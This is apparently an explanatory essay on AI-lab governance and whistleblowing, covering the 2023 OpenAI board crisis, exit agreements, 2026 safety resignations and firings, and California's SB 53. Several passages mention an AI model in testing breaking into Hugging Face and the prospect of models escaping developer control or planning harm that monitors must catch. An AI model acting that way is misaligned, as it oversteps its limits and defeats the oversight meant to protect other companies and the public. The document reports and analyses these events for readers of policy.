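Trust and safety were less separate than Toner suggested in her first interview, because directors who cannot rely on the chief executive's account of a safety review cannot supervise safety, even if they have no objection to any particular model.

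Altman denied the accusations at the trial. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Under questioning from Molo, he also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, had already answered the complaint about ChatGPT. They wrote in The Economist in 2024 that OpenAI had released it as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

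That is a fair explanation of why Altman might not have thought the launch important enough to mention, but it does not answer the other examples. Four people who worked closely with Altman have now testified under oath and criticised his honesty. This is substantial evidence, although their accounts are not independent. Sutskever relied on Murati, and Toner said that what Sutskever and Murati told the directors had materially advanced the board's own concerns. The directors' complaints about what Altman had kept from the board are the strongest part of the case, because the directors knew first-hand what he had not told them.

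### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and other researchers published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Altman was furious. Toner says he then lied to other directors to get her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. The alleged lie concerned another director, whom TechCrunch identifies as McCauley. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026), the court heard that Altman had told Sutskever this director thought Toner should resign, and that she denied ever saying so.

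McCauley's opinion mattered because she could have supplied the fourth vote needed to force Toner out. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have made up three of the six votes. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and had supported it "at least at one point", which is surprising because he had been considering Altman's own removal for about a year.

Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for Toner, as a director, to publish the paper. A director's criticism does more damage than an outsider's because readers assume she has inside knowledge. Unlike most employees, Toner could also raise her concerns directly with the chief executive and the board. On the other hand, her duty was to OpenAI's mission, not its reputation, and she was a professional AI policy researcher when OpenAI appointed her. Her research would have been worth less if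 she had been obliged to leave OpenAI out of it or to praise the company.

It would have helped if the board had required directors to show colleagues any work that discussed OpenAI before publication, and to disclose in it that they were board members, without giving the chief executive a veto. But even if the paper was a mistake, it did not entitle Altman to misreport what another director had said. If he did so, he confirmed a suspicion that the directors already had.

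### From dismissal to reinstatement

OpenAI announced the decision on Friday 17 November, saying that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI over several years, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no warning. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons, and thought there might have been "jealousies".

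Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. At a hastily arranged meeting afterwards, at least two of them asked him whether it was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", The Information reported. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were ringing employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice).

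OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. She had a point legally, because the directors' duty was to the mission and not to the company's survival, but her remark is unlikely to have reassured employees whose jobs and savings depended on OpenAI. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought the answer at that moment was "definitely" no.

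By Sunday the directors were negotiating with Altman while looking for someone to replace him. They issued a statement that day defending the dismissal as the only way to "advance and defend the mission". They said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but again gave no example. Murati, their interim chief executive, told Nadella in a text message that she was not signing a statement, apparently this one.

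Altman and Murati exchanged 78 messages between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. When he asked whether things looked "directionally good or bad", she replied that they were "very bad". He offered to walk away if that would help. She told him that the directors had explained all their reasons to her and were sure of their decision. Altman asked why, then, they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.

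Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. On Monday morning, *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) described them as already working there, but neither ever took the job. Microsoft was also willing to hire everyone else at OpenAI. Nadella told the court that he had wanted to "hang on to the band" and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining a competitor. He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026).

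The offer made it much easier for employees to threaten to leave. On Monday they sent the board a letter saying that they might move to Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported more than 730 signatures, and the number soon passed 750, out of a staff of about 770. The signatories, with Murati's name first on the list, condemned the process by which the board had removed the two men and complained that it had replaced her against the company's interests.

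Sutskever also signed the employees' letter, three days after the board announced the dismissal he had proposed. He publicly expressed regret for his part in the board's actions and later testified that he changed sides to try to save the company from destruction. Murati gave a similar reason for supporting Altman's return, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

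Campbell also signed, although she worked on AI safety and had no particular wish to strengthen Altman. She told the jury she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to safety. Her signature therefore does not show that she trusted Altman to be honest.

Other employees had financial reasons to sign the letter. TechCrunch notes that the dismissal came during a tender offer, which would let employees sell some of their shares to investors. If OpenAI collapsed, those shares might be worth very little. Sutskever said he had not been worried about his own equity. The letter does not show how many of his colleagues signed out of loyalty to Altman, to protect their money, or to avoid being among the twenty or so who had not signed.

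Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever had voted to reinstate him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Taylor and Summers joined. According to California Insider, Altman later pointed out that, technically, the outgoing board had dismissed him, rehired him and appointed the new directors.

### The talks about merging with Anthropic

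That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, with Dario Amodei leading the combined organisation. Everyone agrees that the two sides spoke, but there is disagreement about who began the talks and how many of OpenAI's directors wanted them to succeed.

The Information reported that month, citing one person with direct knowledge, that OpenAI's board had tried to persuade Dario Amodei to replace Altman, and that he had quickly declined. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He remembered a call on the Saturday or Sunday in which Dario and Daniela Amodei expressed excitement about a merger with OpenAI but raised practical obstacles, which soon ended the discussion. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He said that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner seemed the most supportive.

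When the deposition became public, Toner wrote in a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* that she had not made the call happen, and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. At the trial she called a merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The two statements are compatible, because a director can think an option worth discussing without favouring it. Sutskever disliked the proposal so much that he may have mistaken his colleagues' willingness to listen for support. No published record of the call settles who is right.

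OpenAI's lawyer also asked Sutskever about Toner's past ties to Open Philanthropy and, through it, to Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband. Sutskever knew of these ties only vaguely. They are a reason to ask whether Toner could judge a merger with Anthropic impartially, but they are not evidence that she was trying to help Anthropic.

The directors had few alternatives by then. According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, Toner testified that OpenAI's entire executive team was threatening to resign, and Murati had become unwilling to serve as interim chief executive. A merger with Anthropic also had some basis in OpenAI's stated principles. Its 2018 charter promised to stop competing with another project and help it instead, if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and was close to building artificial general intelligence first. But nobody could say with confidence in November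 2023 that Anthropic was close to building it. Many employees would probably have refused to work for a rival they had not chosen, so a merger might have driven away the staff the directors were trying to keep.

### What the WilmerHale review found

The new board asked Taylor and Summers to investigate the dismissal, and they hired the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024, but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the former directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without investigating fully, letting Altman respond or telling important partners in advance. The new board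 expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman regained his seat on the board.

OpenAI's critics and defenders can each quote half of the main finding. The finding that Altman's behaviour did not oblige the directors to remove him shows little, because boards may dismiss a chief executive for many reasons short of misconduct. The published summary does not establish whether he lied to the directors.

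Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but felt too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. During the negotiations that November, Altman, Nadella and other Microsoft executives had exchanged messages about which candidates for the new board they would accept. Scott called one of them, the former Google Cloud chief executive Diane Greene, a "strong, strong no", according to GeekWire. This is a good reason to publish the report itself, though it does not prove that the review was biased.

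### Why the dismissal failed

Sutskever blamed poor preparation, testifying that the board had rushed because its members were inexperienced "in board matters". Much of the evidence supports him. Toner acknowledged that the directors had not heard from Altman or Brockman, pulled their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor. They had no permanent successor ready, and they depended on Murati without making sure that she would defend them. Toner complained that Murati had been "remarkably passive" and had shown no interest in telling her team how much she had influenced the decision. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." If the directors had known on Thursday how Murati would act, they might have chosen a different interim chief executive or waited.

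The directors kept their plan secret because they believed that Altman manipulated the board's processes and would use any warning to stop them. But they could have prepared a detailed explanation for the morning after the vote without revealing the plan beforehand. They could also have suspended Altman while a law firm investigated, which would have given them time to question the people named in the memo. Employees would probably have found a suspension easier to accept than an unexplained dismissal.

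Better preparation by the board might not have been enough. Murati had heard the directors' reasons at length by Sunday night and still worked for Altman's return. Campbell signed the letter because she feared what Microsoft would do with OpenAI's staff, and explaining Altman's faults would not have removed that fear.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make employees stay, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors had no vote on its directors. Microsoft therefore had little reason to accept the directors' judgement, and it could offer the staff jobs. Altman has said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure.

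Toner and McCauley similarly argued in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They have an interest in this explanation, since it takes some of the blame off their own planning. It also needs qualifying, because the directors kept enough bargaining power to secure an outside investigation, keep D'Angelo on the board and deny Altman a seat for the first few months. They might have won more with Murati's public support and a convincing account of their reasons.

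Others think the directors failed because they made the wrong decision. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was OpenAI's first venture investor, argued that week that the wrong boards can damage companies, and accused OpenAI's board of misapplying "effective altruism". He had a large financial interest in the outcome, and the directors' own accounts give little reason to think that effective altruist beliefs explain the dismissal. The unchecked claims in the memo and the company's near-collapse, which WilmerHale found the directors had not anticipated, are better arguments that the decision was wrong. Even a dishonest chief executive may be worth keeping for a while if removing him would drive the organisation's staff to a company less concerned with safety.

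But the revolt is poor evidence that the accusations were false. Most signatories of the letter had not seen the memo or the examples the directors had in mind, and they objected mainly to how the board had acted. Sutskever's change of sides is just as ambiguous. He supported Altman's return because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed, yet at the trial he still described Altman's conduct as "not conducive to any grand goal". When Eddy asked him in the deposition whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he said no.

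## Resignation, silence agreements and dismissal for sharing information

An employee who loses an argument about safety can resign and tell the public why. Until May 2024, an OpenAI employee who did so risked losing pay they had already earned.

### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", rights to a share of the company's future profits that employees earned gradually. Exit papers obtained by Kelsey Piper for Vox in May 2024 showed that the company could cancel a departing employee's "vested", or fully earned, units unless the person signed a general release within 60 days. At most companies, vested equity belongs to the employee for good. Some people had only a week to decide whether to sign. The release included a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, and forbade the person to reveal that the agreement existed.

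OpenAI also controlled when former employees could sell their units. Its shares did not trade on an exchange, so staff could sell only at occasional sales that the company arranged with investors. The papers allowed OpenAI to exclude people from these sales, which could leave them with valuable units they had no way to sell.

OpenAI did not need these terms to protect its secrets, because staff had already promised confidentiality when they joined, and that promise still applied after they left. The non-disparagement agreement also covered opinions about public facts, so a former safety researcher would have breached it by calling OpenAI's published safety rules weak.

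Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company or mentioning the agreement itself, and he expected to lose his equity as a result. The New York Times put that equity at about $1.7 million, and he estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but he still could not reveal its confidential information. He drew attention to the agreement by writing about his decision on LessWrong, an online forum.

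Altman responded on 18 May, a day after Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, so the signature does not prove that he lied. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and took the blame for the delay. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

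OpenAI has said it never cancelled vested equity, and nobody has produced a counterexample. But the threat alone could keep people quiet, and nobody knows how many people signed and said nothing.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, as co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone raising a safety concern. Refusing these terms would have cost a departing employee less than refusing OpenAI's, because severance is extra money an employer offers, whereas OpenAI threatened equity that employees already held.

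### The right to warn

Kokotajlo was one of the thirteen people behind the open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over AI risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
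3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let staff raise concerns about risk with the public as well as those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had dropped most of its non-disparagement terms by then. It told reporters that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

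The request to protect people who publish confidential information was much more controversial. Josh Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected that it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, which could itself be dangerous and would make them lose their colleagues' trust. A memo explaining how a safeguard fails helps anyone who wants to defeat it, and a description of a training method helps a rival. Secrecy can also help safety discussions, because an engineer who expects an email to appear in a newspaper may be less willing to write that a test went badly.

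AI companies have reason to worry about theft. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (October 2026) mentioned the recent arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

The signatories had anticipated part of the objection. They accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. But they did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. An employee who has lost an argument with managers is likely to think the process has failed, and the managers are likely to disagree.

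The objection is strongest when an employee wants to go to the press, and weaker when the employee wants to tell a regulator or an outside auditor who understands the material and must keep it secret. A company that gives staff a dependable way to reach such people has a better case for punishing leaks to journalists.

### Four public resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 and posted his farewell letter on X. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions", and that he hoped to study poetry. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Many readers took the letter as an accusation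 against the company, but Sharma gave no example and named no decision or model.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, resigned the same day, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for The New York Times, she wrote that she feared the need for revenue would lead OpenAI to weaken its advertising rules, as she believed had happened at Facebook. She expected the first advertisements to follow those rules, and did not think advertising was wrong in itself. But people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, and she thought advertising based on this information could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She suggested alternatives, including charging businesses more to subsidise other users and giving an independent body real power over the use of personal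 data. OpenAI says that it labels advertisements, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and does not sell conversations to advertisers.

Hitzig did not need to disclose confidential information to make her case, because the advertisements were public. She made a prediction that readers can check in a few years.

Jacob Coxon's resignation drew much more attention. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September he announced in seven posts on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported 100 million views within two days. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) counted 169 million by 13 September, about 28 times as many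 as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so many fewer people will have read the posts carefully.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied that he mostly agreed with Coxon, but under the plan he then published, Anthropic would keep building. As paddo observed, Coxon and Amodei seem to have disagreed about what a company that accepts the facts should do, rather than about the facts themselves.

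*Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon told Axios he left two months before his stock options would have vested. This makes it hard to argue that he resigned for money. It also shows that an ordinary vesting schedule can make leaving expensive even without a silence agreement.

By 12 September, Anthropic had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Coxon's posts may have led the companies to make these promises sooner. But OpenAI was already under pressure over the Hugging Face break-in, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had examined in a detailed report in August.

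David Robinson quit OpenAI after three and a half years, where he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the culture more than any missing rule, and wanted rigour like that of a nuclear plant.

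He mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, but this does not address his objection to strengthening safeguards only after they fail. A better reply would be that real use exposes faults that no advance test would find. That argument was persuasive when the likely fault was a rude or false answer, but it is much less persuasive when the fault may be a break-in at another company.

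### What a resignation costs the people who stay

Hirschman worried that the people most likely to object would leave first, which fits OpenAI in 2024. In August of that year, Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He did not think those who left had coordinated their departures, and described "people sort of individually giving up". OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record. The count was one former employee's estimate, and the company could have hired others for similar work, but losing experienced people so quickly must have weakened the group's influence.

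Robinson's departure did similar damage. He wrote that he was "among the longest-tenured employees" at OpenAI, which indicates that few of his colleagues could remember its earlier launches. Whoever writes the next safety report will probably know less about what went wrong with the previous ones. Coxon's departure did less direct damage to a safety team because he did not work on one.

A resignation can also make it easier for others to speak. Coxon's resignation drew attention to Hubinger's frank reply, which carried weight because Hubinger was still on staff. OpenAI still had plenty of internal dissent after two years of departures. Its staff contributed 394 signatures to the petition Pacing the Frontier, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

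Resigning can inform the public, but it can also weaken opposition inside the organisation. Which effect is larger depends on what the person knows and what they could still change. A team leader who can still delay a launch gives up far more influence by leaving than a researcher whom managers no longer consult, and a vague farewell letter does not make up for that loss. A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date within months as new models replace the old ones. People who think a company is handling safety well rarely resign to announce it, so public resignations are a biased sample of staff opinion.

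### Two earlier disputes over dismissals

The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Izmailov has said little in public about his dismissal. Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, gave a long account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June.

Aschenbrenner said he had written a document about preparing for artificial general intelligence and, after removing what he considered sensitive, had sent it to three outside researchers for comment. When he asked what had been confidential, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for such AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the real cause was an earlier memo in which he had called the company's protection against foreign spies badly inadequate, and which he had shared with some directors after a security incident.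 He said that managers had reprimanded him for sharing it and later told him it was a major reason he was being fired rather than warned. OpenAI told The New York Times that his concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

By his own account, Aschenbrenner sent a work document to outsiders without clearing it with the company. OpenAI has not published the document, so nobody outside can say whether it contained a real secret. Both explanations could be partly true, since an employer annoyed with someone may search harder for a breach and find one.

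In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, after a leave of absence, accusing her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The case did not involve a leak, but Beiermeister had opposed OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT produce erotic content for adults. According to The Wall Street Journal, she doubted that the company could keep such material away from teenagers or reliably block content about child sexual exploitation. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

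No one disputes that she opposed the plan and was dismissed, but no court or outside investigator has published a finding on the discrimination complaint. The Financial Times reported in March that OpenAI had shelved the erotic feature indefinitely. Others at the company may therefore have come to share her doubts, but the decision does not show why she lost her job.

### The three researchers dismissed in October 2026

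The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). A week later the three published an open letter to the company's safety committee and two other oversight groups. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). The company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

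OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the fired safety team members allegedly broke, or how. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

The researchers' accounts differ. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when OpenAI asked METR to investigate the break-in. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He said OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR.

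Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models "monitorable", meaning that people can read a model's written reasoning and notice when it plans something harmful. Korbak and colleagues say that he coordinated this work with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

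Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, she had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared among her own, and she said that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

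According to reports later in October, OpenAI was also suspicious because it had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, deleted messages automatically. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI that may work against its developers. Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. They also deny being the source for a 1 September article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and point out that the article undermined their own work on monitoring.

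Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people who handle sensitive material use them as a precaution. Ilya Sutskever sent OpenAI's directors his memo about Altman this way. But disappearing messages also destroy the record that might have cleared the researchers, and an employer investigating a leak could reasonably ask why staff were discussing work in messages it could not review.

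OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after an investigation, and at least Korbak and Balesni had regular contact with outsiders as part of their work. Little else is settled. Nobody has published a message in which any of them revealed a secret, or a written statement of the reasons for their dismissal. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was writing its policies as it went along. If they are right, Korbak may have broken a rule that did not exist when he acted. OpenAI could help settle this, while protecting its secrets and its staff's privacy, by showing an independent lawyer the dated policies and the evidence against each person.

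Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the case on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which assumes the point in dispute. They asked for answers by 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

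The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its reply to an earlier letter from the group's leader, Greg Casar of Texas. The episode helps explain why people outside the company were reluctant to take its word, though it does not show why the three researchers lost their jobs a few months later.

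Korbak and colleagues say that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what is allowed. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. The claim is still plausible, because it is hard for staff to follow a rule that the company will not identify. Such fear and uncertainty would be harmful even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

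Aschenbrenner in 2024 and Balesni in 2026 both say they removed sensitive details themselves before sharing a document. A company could avoid this kind of dispute by naming someone who must clear such material within a few days and keep a copy of what they approved. The copy would let the employee prove they had permission, or let the company prove a breach if the employee sent something else. The three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, though not for this procedure.

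They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, so it has not stopped working with METR. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised in September. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but also thought the agreements fell short of the promise. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, made under the White House Accord. Nobody has shown that the dismissals were connected to the narrower terms.

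## Whistleblower protection in law

Many of the dangers that worry AI staff involve no violation of the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how little protection American law gives people who report such dangers. The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them. The federal statutes for private companies mostly deal with particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws require a legal violation.

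Sayidali and colleagues give the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model under test might escape and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have stopped OpenAI from dismissing that employee.

How well a whistleblower law protects a particular person depends on whom it covers, what they may report, to whom, how sure they must be, what a court can do about retaliation, and who must prove the reason for a dismissal. A weakness in any of these can defeat a claim. For example, employers seldom admit to dismissing someone for raising a concern, so an employee who has to prove the motive will often lose.

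### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, contains protections specifically for AI staff. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

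*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, reported that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and that only OpenAI counted as large. A single model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is enough to qualify, so others may have joined them since. But computing power is an imperfect guide to which companies matter. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used less computing power than the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that.

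The special protections apply to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, and harmful theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. LawAI thinks the definition could include anyone working on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading is correct. The law leaves out contractors.

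**What.** Covered employees may report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

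- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A danger to ten people does not qualify, and neither does a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, however large. LawAI adds that hundreds of deaths might not count if they happened at different times and in different ways. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

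The statute protects covered employees who report a danger, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Its list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, determines only which employees the law covers. The statute therefore does not support the San Francisco Public Press's report that, except for predicted catastrophes and violations of law, staff are protected only after a safety problem has hurt someone.

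SB 53 also helps employees outside the covered group, because it makes some careless conduct illegal. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a violation of law, which now includes a breach of these duties. LawAI considers this SB 53's main achievement.

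A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include the press or outside evaluators such as METR, and it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority". The Attorney General can sue over a violation but, as LawAI notes, has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, so an employee could make a protected report to an official who is unable to act on it.

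Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on the status of its investigation and any action it has taken. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. OpenAI's general procedure for safety concerns does not guarantee its directors such updates.

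Employees need "reasonable cause to believe" that their information shows a violation or a danger, so they can be wrong and still be protected. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy overstated this test in telling the San Francisco Public Press that employees would have to "demonstrably prove" how much damage a risk would cause. The threshold may still deter people from reporting, because nobody can predict with much confidence whether a novel failure would injure 40 people or 60.

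The internal channel requires only good faith, which is a lower standard. LawAI points out that an honest but poorly informed employee could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and then find they have no claim under SB 53 because their belief was sincere but not reasonable.

An employee can sue and ask for a temporary order against the company while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company may have to pay the lawyers' fees of an employee who wins.

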